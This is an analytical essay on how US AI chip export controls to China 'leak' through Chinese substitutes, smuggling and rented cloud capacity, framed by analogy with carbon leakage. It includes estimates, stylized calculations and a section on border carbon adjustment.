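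*Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The cost of renting Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Meanwhile, Downing reported that black-market prices for B300 racks had surged to $2.8 million. An embargo on one buyer should raise the price for that buyer and lower it for everyone else. Both price changes fit that pattern, though a few weeks of data can't establish the cause. If American customers replace Chinese ones in the Malaysian data centres, the chips will do as much computing as before, but none of it will count as leakage.

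The higher black-market price also gives smugglers more reason to supply China. Tang and Tran expected tighter cloud rules to push some companies towards buying hardware, legally or illegally. If that happens, China will replace part of the computing it loses abroad with computing at home, and a count of cancelled rentals will overstate the rules' effect.

The Chinese lab Moonshot could need a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release takes a fixed amount of computing, a doubled interval implies that about half of Moonshot's computing is abroad. This inference is rough because Moonshot could buy other chips or train more efficiently. The sources' estimate also assumes a complete loss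 of access, which the rule does not require.

The newspaper's sources also said that Z.AI, another Chinese lab, had missed the November target for its GLM-5.5 model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation (training a model on another model's answers). The new rule could delay the model further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI's existing delay is therefore not evidence that the rule works, and any further delay will be hard to attribute to the loss of chips alone.

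## Innovation that the policy provokes abroad

A carbon price rewards anyone who invents a way to use less fuel. If a German company designs a cement kiln that burns a fifth less coal, it can also sell the kiln in India, where emissions are free. The Indian plants that install it emit less, which helps offset the emissions that moved to India through trade and cheaper fuel. If the savings exceed those emissions, leakage is negative.

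Chip controls reward a different kind of invention, the design of replacements for the restricted chips. A Chinese company that designs a good replacement can sell it to customers who can't buy the American original, and every extra chip it sells because of the control adds to leakage.

### Clean technology that spreads

Gerlagh and Kuik (2007), in *Carbon Leakage with International Technology Spillovers*, calculated how much new technology it would take to make carbon leakage negative. In their model, all countries buy fuel on one world market and can use any new fuel-saving technology. When one region taxes carbon, fuel use elsewhere changes for two reasons:

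Change in foreign fuel use = extra use because fuel is cheaper − fuel saved by new technology

The saving grows with γ, the share of companies' switch away from fuel that comes from new technology rather than from technology they already have. Leakage is negative if:

γ > [αε + (1 − α)μ]² ÷ [(1 − α)μψ]

Here α is fuel's share of production costs, ε is the demand elasticity for energy-intensive goods, μ measures how easily companies can replace fuel with other inputs using existing technology, and ψ is the supply elasticity of fuel. With α = 0.1, ε = μ = 0.5 and ψ = 2, γ must be above about 0.28. If ψ is only 0.1, γ would have to be far above 1, which is impossible for a share. Fuel producers then sell almost as much as before at whatever price they can get, so someone burns most of the fuel that the taxed region gives up.

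Gerlagh and Kuik then added the mechanism to GTAP-E, the CGE model that Beck and colleagues later used for Denmark. They simulated the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Without any spread of technology, leakage is 13.8% if the United States and Australia take part and 16.8% if they don't. Leakage becomes negative once γ reaches 0.2–0.3. About half of the leakage without technology spread occurs in China and India, where emissions also respond unusually strongly to the new technology.

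In this model, innovation affects leakage only if it crosses borders. The results therefore depend heavily on the assumption that technology spreads freely, and Gerlagh and Kuik accept that political, institutional and economic barriers would slow its spread. The emissions cuts that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found at multinationals' sites outside Europe may be an example of technology crossing borders.

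### What inventors choose to work on

*Carbon Leakage Revisited* (Di Maria and van der Werf, 2006) models two countries that are identical except that one caps its emissions. Both make an energy-intensive good and a labour-intensive good, and inventors choose which good to design machines for. Economists call this directed technical change.

The cap makes energy scarcer, which raises the price of energy-intensive goods and makes machines for producing them more valuable. But it also shrinks the market for those machines, because there is less energy to run them. Which effect is stronger depends on σ, which measures how strongly buyers turn away from energy when its relative price rises. If σ is above 1, the smaller market matters more, and inventors shift to machines for labour-intensive goods. If σ is below 1, the higher price matters more, and they design more machines that use energy.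 Leakage still falls in that case, because each unit of energy produces more and buyers don't want much more of the product.

Whether the country without a cap uses more energy depends on the return to energy there relative to the return to labour. Let S be the world supply of energy relative to labour. With fixed technology, this relative return is proportional to S^(−1/σ). When inventors respond to the cap, it is proportional to S^(σ − 2). The table shows what happens if the cap reduces S by 10%.

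| σ | Change in return, fixed technology | Change in return, inventors respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +7.3% | +5.4% |
| 2 | +5.4% | 0% |
| 2.5 | +4.3% | −5.1% |

Leakage is therefore positive when σ is below 2, zero at 2 and negative above 2. Di Maria and van der Werf leave open whether the real value is above 2. They also assume that inventors hold patents in both countries and that both countries can use every design.

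### Why a chip control has the opposite effect

The same reasoning can be applied to chips, although neither model was built for them. A carbon cap gives inventors conflicting incentives, but a chip control encourages them to develop a Chinese substitute by both raising its price and enlarging its market, because customers who used to buy American chips need another supplier.

A climate coalition wants foreign factories to make more steel with less coal, but the United States doesn't want Chinese laboratories to train better models with fewer chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes Chinese developers adapting to the export controls with efficient models and better software. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. Such savings weaken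 the controls, but they don't count as leakage because China gets no extra chips.

Export controls can also give Chinese suppliers more dependable customers. In CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026), Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell write that Beijing pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but the results were disappointing because foreign chips were generally better. Once those companies feared losing their foreign suppliers, they had their own reason to buy a worse Chinese product.

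Early customers are especially valuable to a toolmaker, because engineers find many of a machine's faults only when a factory runs it. Hwatsing, a Chinese company that makes machines for polishing wafers flat, gets help with its research from the large Chinese chipmakers that use them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Economists call improvement through experience learning by doing. Suppose a toolmaker's cost per machine falls by 20% each time its total output doubles. If an export control raises its total sales from 100 machines to 400, output doubles twice and each machine costs 36% less to make.

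The Chinese state supplies much of the money. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* records that it announced a third national chip fund, worth $47.5 billion, in May 2024, and Shivakumar and colleagues put total public funding since 2014 at about $150 billion. Subsidies and controls probably reinforce each other, since the state can pay for new machines but can't easily make factory managers trust them, and controls leave those managers with fewer alternatives.

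### Evidence from Chinese companies

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods with possible military uses. The draft covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 before the rule took effect. They compared Chinese companies that had imported products in any of the 59 controlled categories with companies that had imported only products in the removed ones.

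Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5% of their earlier average. Imports from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. The affected companies raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, and these effects grew over time. The largest response came from Chinese suppliers that had sold the controlled products to these companies before the rule. Their patent applications in the related technologies rose by 361%, with no significant increase in their other patents.

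The 361% may sound larger than it is, because few of these suppliers patented in the restricted fields to begin with. The share that did so in a given year rose by only 4.4 percentage points. The two groups of products also differ in ways that could affect the result. Officials sorted products partly by their military usefulness and by whether other countries sold them. Chinese military spending was rising at the time, so companies that bought militarily useful goods might have increased their research anyway.

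In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for companies on the Entity List. They matched each listed company with an unlisted one in the same sector with a similar patent record. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality, measured by citations from later patents. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors.

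*Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also used matched companies but found that listing increased innovation, a result that Bonnet and colleagues cite. The effect was significant for companies that depended heavily on American imports and for those that sold only within China. The two findings may be compatible, because losing access to a component gives a company a reason to develop its own, but losing research partners makes that harder to do.

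Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, studied listed companies on Chinese stock markets from 2010 to 2017. They found that export controls harmed innovation at first, partly by lowering the quality of imported inputs, but in the long run pushed companies to spend more on their own research.

A company added to the Entity List could file more patents and still supply fewer chips than before, because its business may have shrunk. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that being listed cut a company's revenue by 58%, its employment by 33% and its assets by 36%, though it did not generally put the company out of business. Some of the lost business may have moved to new affiliates that the data don't identify.

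Suppliers to the restricted companies are more relevant to leakage because they are the most likely to make substitutes. The evidence about them is also more consistent. Cao and colleagues found a modest increase in patenting in the fields that supply technology to the restricted ones, despite a decrease at listed companies. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (2025) reports that Chinese suppliers' shares rose by 3.48% relative to the market after a customer was listed, while American suppliers' shares fell by 2.93%. It also reports that state-owned companies led the increase in innovation among Chinese suppliers. In Liu and colleagues' study, the increase among the affected importers came mainly from companies the state did not own. That difference may reflect the growth of state funding since 2007.

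### Research by American companies

A control can also narrow the American lead by leaving American companies with less money for research. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, a report from the think tank ITIF, modelled a complete end to American chip sales to China, which goes much further than the present controls. American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. If they spent a constant fifth of their revenue on research, that spending would fall by about $15 billion. Only $9 billion of the lost sales would go to mainland Chinese companies, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would together gain about $62 billion.

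If less American research means that American chips improve more slowly, a Chinese chip of a given quality becomes a better substitute for them. The reduction in research isn't leakage in itself, because it doesn't give China any chips.

The leading chip companies show little sign of this so far. In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher examined the 30 companies in a major index of semiconductor shares, most of them American. He identified the companies affected by the controls from what managers told investors, and compared research spending in the two years before and after each control.

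| Control | Growth in research spending, affected companies | Growth, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, May 2019 | About 30% | About 30% |
| Chip and equipment controls, October 2022 | 68% | 27% |

After the 2019 listing, patent applications also grew faster at the affected companies, by 21% compared with 12% at other companies. Applications filed after October 2022 were not yet available, because patent offices publish them about 18 months after filing.

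The 68% increase doesn't mean that controls encourage American research, because demand for AI data centre chips boomed after the October 2022 controls targeted them. A company whose research budget grew by 68% might have increased it by 80% if it could have sold freely to China. CSIS's company study also used the index as it stood in September 2024, near the end of the period, so it probably over-represents companies that had done well.

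Anwar and colleagues found that listing a Chinese customer reduced innovation at its American suppliers. A typical supplier in that wider sample had no AI boom to make up for its lost sales. The risk to research is therefore probably greatest for companies that depend on sales to China and face weak demand elsewhere.

### How much of the toolmakers' growth to count

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly since 2019, though from a low base. CSET used sales figures from the market research firm TechInsights to calculate their share of the world market.

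| Equipment | Chinese share, 2019 | Chinese share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers for simple chips | 45% | 69% |
| Dry etching | About 2% | 11% |
| Physical vapour deposition, which coats wafers with thin films | 1% | 10% |
| All deposition | 2% | 7% |
| Etching and cleaning | Under 3% | Almost 9% |

Naura, China's best-known toolmaker, accounted for all of the growth in physical vapour deposition and about half of China's sales in dry etching. Chinese companies made almost no progress in lithography and had less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, which the most advanced chips require. These figures leave out machines that a company builds only for its own use, so they may miss some Chinese progress.

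Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 10–15% before the controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, according to CSIS's localization report. Other estimates are lower, such as Huatai Securities' 21% for the second quarter of 2025. The 35% exceeds the 30% target that China set in 2015 for the end of 2025, so most of the increase might have happened without the controls.

If the share started at 12.5%, it rose by 22.5 percentage points to 35%. Only the part of that growth that the controls added can count as leakage. If the self-sufficiency programme alone would have reached its 30% target, the controls added 5 points, or about a fifth of the growth. If the share would have stalled at 15% without the controls, they added 20 points, or almost nine-tenths.

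China's record with such targets makes the lower counterfactual share more believable. The same programme aimed for Chinese factories to make 70% of the chips China uses by 2025, but they made only about 30%. Toolmakers had also won few customers by 2021, despite state support since 2014. But new machines take years to develop, so some of the recent sales may result from earlier subsidies. China has also built many factories for older chips, and Bonnet and colleagues attribute the growth in its production capacity mainly to long-planned industrial policy.

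Timing alone can't show whether the controls provoked innovation in China. CSIS's localization report notes that Chinese chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022 after the controls began, but they began in October, so most of that year's output came before them. The 2007 rule was easier to study because officials had dropped some products from it, and these served as a comparison. A similar comparison is much harder to find for the recent controls because China directs its subsidies at the same advanced equipment that the United States restricts.

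Even growth that the controls caused isn't always leakage. Shivakumar and colleagues think the recent gains mostly come from machines for making older chips, and Chinese factories could still have bought many of these machines abroad. When a factory buys a Naura machine instead of an American one that it could still have bought, the American company loses a customer, but China doesn't gain anything that the controls blocked. The purchase may still lead to leakage later if Naura uses the revenue and experience to develop a machine that China can't import.

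### Whether denied equipment slows the effort

Some supporters of strict controls argue that a strong incentive to make advanced chips is useless without the machines to make them. In testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) called for China-wide restrictions on all equipment capable of advanced production. He argued that narrower restrictions can't reliably stop Chinese chipmakers from advancing, because controls on individual companies can't keep up with China's building programme and complicated corporate structures.

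Leakage from Chinese production depends on both the incentive to make more chips and the shortage of machines. Suppose higher demand makes Chinese factories want to produce 50% more advanced chips, but missing equipment cuts what they can produce by 40%. Output is then 1.5 × 0.6, or 90% of what it would have been without controls, so leakage is negative. If Chinese toolmakers later reduce the shortfall from 40% to 10%, output rises to 135% of the level without controls and leakage becomes positive.

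The evidence from lithography supports McGuire. Chinese companies have only 4% of the world market even for an older kind of lithography machine used to make legacy chips. CSIS's localization report criticizes the controls but accepts that they have so far kept Chinese factories from moving beyond 7-nanometre chips, a generation that leading foreign factories passed years ago. It also mentions reports that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen have built an extreme ultraviolet machine, partly from second-hand components. A working prototype would be a major achievement, but ASML's customers need machines that run almost continuously for years.

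The argument is weaker for etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers already supply about 40% of their home market. A ban on selling foreign machines of these types anywhere in China would cause shortages at first, but it would give Naura and other Chinese toolmakers the rest of that market. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends largely on how long the United States needs it to work.

### After a control ends

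Leakage through the fuel price would mostly disappear if the climate policy ended, because the price of oil would rise again and foreign buyers would stop burning the extra fuel. The effect of an invention would last longer, because its developer has already paid for the research.

A temporary export control can create a permanent foreign competitor. For example, a Chinese company might need to spend $1 billion to develop a chip that costs $5,000 to make, and expect to sell 200,000 of them. If competition from an American rival keeps the price at $8,000, the company would earn $600 million before development costs, so it wouldn't develop the chip. If a control raises the price to $15,000, it would earn $2 billion, so it would go ahead. Once the chip exists, the company can keep selling it after the control ends, because it still earns $3,000 on each one at a price of $8,000.

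Climate policy benefits from the same effect, because a more efficient kiln still saves coal after the carbon price that prompted it is removed. As a historical precedent involving trade restrictions, Liu and colleagues cite Juhász (2018), who found that a blockade during the Napoleonic Wars led French manufacturers to adopt mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting effects on industrial development.

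Chinese policy may keep the substitutes in use even when foreign products return. According to CSIS's localization report, after Washington approved H200 sales, Beijing encouraged companies not to buy American accelerators "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planned to limit imports. Chinese telecom operators were reportedly ordered in 2024 to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Without that pressure, some buyers would probably go back to foreign suppliers, since Chinese customers preferred foreign chips and tools for decades.

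A yearly leakage rate can't measure the effects that remain after a control ends, because the rate is divided by the amount the United States withholds, which is then zero. The new Chinese chips may add to China's computing power, or they may only replace American chips that China could buy again. Even in the second case, a later control would achieve less, because more Chinese customers would already have another supplier.

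## Measuring leakage from AI chip controls

A leakage rate for AI accelerators compares what a control removed with what came back because of it. A control removes the computing power that Nvidia and other controlled firms would otherwise have sold to the target country. Some of it can return by four routes:

Leakage rate = (extra domestic output + extra third-country sales + diverted chips + extra rented capacity) ÷ computing power withheld × 100%

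As with carbon, the formula should include only amounts the policy caused. Nearly all diverted chips count, because few people would smuggle a chip they could buy legally.

The amount withheld by export controls should exclude sales that Washington still licenses. It should also exclude sales lost to Chinese policy, as when Washington would license an H200 but Beijing tells companies not to buy it.

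Rented chips are hard to add to purchased ones because a purchased chip works for years, while a rented one is available only until the contract ends. If chips last five years, renting 5,000 for one year is equivalent to buying 1,000. Components can also cause double counting. Huawei is China's main designer of AI chips, and its leading 2025 chip contained processor dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A Huawei chip built with smuggled memory should be counted only once, either as domestic output or as diversion.

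### Why chips do not add up

Tonnes of carbon dioxide are interchangeable, but other greenhouse gases need a conversion factor. A tonne of methane causes roughly 28 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century, but about 80 times as much over 20 years. Chips also need a conversion factor, which depends on what the buyer wants to use them for.

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines it as a chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same measure. The measure is simple but reflects only one property of a chip.

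Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia's B300 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which uses an assumed price for the Huawei chip, gives an idea of how much that leaves out.

| Measure | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, in quadrillions of 4-bit operations a second | 13.5 | 2 | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes a second | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| Approximate price | $40,000 | $20,000 | – |
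| Speed per dollar | – | – | 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | – | – | None |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. It often limits how fast a chip can generate answers, because the chip must read the model's parameters repeatedly. A buyer might therefore need nearly seven Ascends to replace one B300 for some jobs and only two for others.

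Large models also run on many chips at once, so the connections between chips matter. Huawei joins 384 chips in one high-speed system and plans systems of 8,192, while Nvidia's current racks join 72. But every chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate with every other at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's largest design share links that may get congested. Software also matters. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. Energy use per operation matters too where electricity is scarce.

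No fixed conversion factor can solve this, because these properties improve at different rates. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, memory size and bandwidth every 3.3–3.4 years, and power consumption about every 15 years. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when measured by an index that includes memory and communication between chips, but 2.6-fold when measured by 8-bit speed alone.

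Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects to judging AI by hardware at all, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. These efficiency gains aren't leakage, which is a good reason not to treat a leakage rate as a measure of how far Chinese AI has caught up.

### A stylized example

The numbers in this example are invented. A control withholds 100,000 accelerators, each rated at one H100-equivalent and priced at $30,000. Domestic and third-country chips cost $12,000 each, smuggled chips cost $50,000, and renting a chip for its whole working life costs $30,000.

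| Route | Extra chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Extra computing power | Extra spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic output | 60,000 | 0.2 | 12,000 | $720 million |
| Third-country sales | 10,000 | 0.3 | 3,000 | $120 million |
| Diverted chips | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | $500 million |
| Rented capacity | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | $150 million |
| Total | 85,000 | – | 30,000 | $1.49 billion |
| **Leakage rate** | **85%** | – | **30%** | **50%** |

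Leakage is 85% by units but 30% by computing power, because most of the replacements are weak. Leakage by revenue falls in between. Weak chips are cheap, which pulls the rate below the unit figure, but smuggled chips cost more than equally fast legal ones, which pushes it back up. If that premium rose, leakage by revenue would rise even if no more chips arrived.

If the 70,000 weaker chips each had 60% of the memory bandwidth of a withheld chip, leakage by bandwidth would be 57%. This may be the most useful of the four rates for a company that mainly runs existing models.

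The baseline matters as much as the unit. Suppose that even without the control, domestic firms would have made another 40,000 chips and Chinese companies would have rented another 3,000 abroad. An analyst who counted these chips as leakage too would get 128% by units and 41% by computing power, and might conclude from the first figure that the control had backfired.

Counting units can also understate leakage. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought over $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking sales of Nvidia's weakened H20 chip there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, because more than half were powerful Blackwells.

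Before the ban, China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s over roughly 14 months, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's rated speed, so China had imported around 1.5 million chips. At that pace, the three-month ban withheld about 315,000 chips. The reported smuggling equals 8% of the withheld sales by units, 26% by revenue and 93% by computing power. By memory bandwidth it is only about 11%, because the H20 has more bandwidth than the H100. None of these percentages is a true leakage rate, because exporting Blackwells to China was illegal before the H20 ban and much of this smuggling would have happened anyway.

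### Chinese production

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, when Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Huawei's 2026 output is therefore about a quarter of Nvidia's by units, but less than 4% by computing power (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million). Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, it is only 6% by computing power.

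About half of those 1.5 million Ascends use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can supply. Another 510,000 depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and only 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei would make about one million H100-equivalents a year. These figures leave out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, which compete with Huawei for the same memory.

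Huawei's total is an upper limit on its contribution to leakage. Nobody has published a credible estimate of what the company would have produced if Chinese customers could have kept buying Nvidia's best chips. It might have sold far fewer Ascends, but it might also have made more of them, or better ones, if the United States had not restricted its access to foreign factories and memory.

### What Nvidia would have sold

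Nvidia's actual sales are comparatively well documented, and Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* reports more confidence in its Nvidia estimates than in those for any other designer. Epoch AI estimates that chips made for China were around 15% of Nvidia's sales in the periods when exporting them was legal. The leakage formula, however, requires the sales Nvidia would have made without controls.

Chinese companies might have bought more than 15% if full-strength chips had been available. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated how much unrestricted H200 exports would shrink the American advantage in computing power. In its estimates, the United States would have between 1.2 and 6.7 times as much computing power as China, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt 4-bit calculations, which the H200 handles less well than newer chips.

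Factory capacity also limits the withheld amount. IFP points out that Chinese orders can take chips from American customers by emptying inventories or using up production capacity. In a tight market, Nvidia could not have filled every Chinese order without delaying someone else's. The amount withheld is then less than Chinese companies wanted to buy.

When the rules change, the types of chip withheld also change. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the recent loosening cuts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. A leakage rate from before the change can't be applied to the period after it without adjustment.

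### Diverted chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate combines two methods, one based on chips that left legitimate supply chains and the other on sellers in China's grey market.

Indictments and news investigations describe diverted or missing chips worth nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of this, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Courts have yet to test many of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The biggest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes it is between 10% and 80%, which implies that total smuggling is between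 1.25 and 10 times the detected amount.

Grey-market listings provide a rough check. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Adjusting for chip quality widens the gap between estimates of smuggling. ChinaTalk's cumulative estimate is 378,000 smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's is 466,000, or 23% more. In H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate is 47% higher (663,000 against 452,000), mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

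The cases also include some resale prices. One broker paid $180 million for servers and resold them for $230 million, while another resold a $50 million purchase for roughly twice that price. Those markups of 28% and 106% are far below the several hundred percent that people sometimes cite. If they are typical, Chinese buyers have found replacements more easily than one would infer from the higher figure.

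More recent estimates are higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. This figure is hard to compare with the others because the conversion from gigawatts depends on the type of chip. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.1 million of them. If the chips were all Blackwells at 2 kilowatts each, they would be equivalent to nearly 1.9 million H100s.

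Part of the SemiAnalysis evidence comes from customs records, which contain at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports a smaller gap for 2024–25, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such gaps can have innocent causes, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it sends the server. If a Taiwanese server passes through Malaysia, China lists it as Taiwanese and Taiwan lists it as an export to Malaysia.

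The customs code also covers ordinary servers, which need no licence. Nanos and colleagues infer from the average value of $350,000–450,000 per unit that many of the shipments contain AI chips. The average is persuasive evidence that the shipments included AI servers, but it isn't enough to tell how many.

### Rented capacity and China's total

Rented capacity is the least well-measured term. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025, about 9 million were available to rent. This is a very loose upper bound on what Chinese companies could have used, because most of those chips serve other customers. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A search limited to South-East Asia would therefore miss some of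 this capacity.

Estimates of China's total computing power can help check the separate terms. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. A Taiwanese news report on the same research, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts China's share at about 18% by number of chips. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies that China had a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

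A second ChinaTalk analysis estimates the number of chips from how much computing Chinese users do. It assumes that 20% of installed chips are running at any moment, within a range of 10–30%, and changing this figure by one percentage point moves the total by roughly 186,000 H100-equivalents. If the total is the amount of computing divided by that percentage, the central estimate must be a little under 4 million. Smuggled or rented chips that other methods miss could explain some of the difference from Epoch AI's 2 million, but so could an error in the 20% assumption. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese computing as a lower bound.

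Comparisons with the United States also vary. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the American advantage at 9 to 1. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) projects about 6 to 1 for 2027, counting everything available to Chinese firms.

Rhodium Group also comes closest to estimating leakage directly. In one of its scenarios, the United States ends remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles its 2027 advantage in computing power to 12 to 1. If the American total stayed the same, Chinese firms would lose half their computing power. Some of that loss would be licensed H200s, which are not leakage, so smuggling and rentals would supply less than half of Chinese firms' computing power. By 2030 the American advantage in this scenario is either 5 to 1 or 17 to 1, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production.

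### A rough leakage rate for 2026

The table below applies the formula to these estimates, leaving out rented capacity. It is an illustration, not a published result. The middle column assumes that the controls caused half of Huawei's 2026 output, that smuggling continued at its 2025 level, and that China would have received 15% of Nvidia's computing power without controls. The other columns use 25% and 10% for that share.

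| H100-equivalents | Low leakage | Middle | High leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra Huawei output | 0 | 440,000 | 880,000 |
| Diverted chips | 189,000 | 480,000 | 1,289,000 |
| Computing power withheld | 5,750,000 | 3,450,000 | 2,300,000 |
| **Leakage rate** | **3%** | **27%** | **94%** |

Measured in number of chips, the middle case gives a leakage rate of about 116%, because the extra Ascends and the smuggled chips total about 1.03 million, while 15% of Nvidia's output is 885,000. So with real estimates, whether the control appears to have backfired also depends on the unit used.

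The 27% matches one of the carbon averages, but the range of 3–94% is too wide for the match to mean anything. The outer columns combine extreme assumptions, so the true rate is probably not close to either end. The table doesn't subtract licensed H200 sales from the withheld amount or include other Chinese chip designers, and both omissions make the rates too low. Sales by third countries are probably small, because few companies outside the United States and China make comparable accelerators. Rentals could matter much more. Every 345,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent for the chips' full lifetime because of the controls would add 10 percentage points to the middle estimate.

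### Whether the data can support a model

Economists disagree about whether a proper model could replace this sort of arithmetic. One proposal is to use input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Economists can use these tables to trace how a steel shortage affects carmakers and then car buyers. Supporters think the same method could trace the effects of a chip restriction through cloud companies and model developers to the firms that use AI.

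Sceptics reply that the necessary data don't exist. Researchers know little about which Chinese companies rent chips, which chips they rent, how many, and from whom. Smuggling volumes are uncertain by a factor of five. Better data on chip sales have helped, but they often don't identify the final buyer.

Epoch AI has since shown that input-output analysis is possible for semiconductors as a whole. In October 2026 it used input-output tables to model a Taiwan crisis and a US–Chinese decoupling, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But the usual input-output model assumes that each industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions. Such a model can estimate the damage if chips disappear, but it can't predict how many of them buyers will replace, which is what a leakage rate measures.

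A model based on elasticities would allow for replacement, but it requires estimates of how strongly each source of supply responds to price. Smuggling prices come from a handful of cases, and the rules have changed so often that few periods are long enough to study. The H20 ban lasted about three months, which gave smugglers time to respond but was too short for anyone to build a new chip factory. Even a good estimate from that period would therefore reveal little about domestic production, the source of supply that matters most by 2030 in Rhodium Group's scenario.

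## Border carbon adjustment and its possible counterparts for chips

A border carbon adjustment (BCA) makes foreign producers pay for their emissions when they sell into a market where local producers already pay. In its simplest form, the charge is:

Charge = emissions from making the good × (carbon price at home − carbon price paid abroad)

Suppose making a tonne of imported steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide. The EU's carbon price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the foreign plant has already paid €10 per tonne at home. The importer owes 2 × (80 − 10), or €140. Adding the €20 paid abroad brings the total carbon cost to €160, the same as for steel from a European plant with equal emissions. The carbon price then gives a European carmaker no reason to switch to the foreign plant. If the foreign plant emitted 2.5 tonnes, the charge would be €175, so foreign companies also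 gain by cutting emissions.

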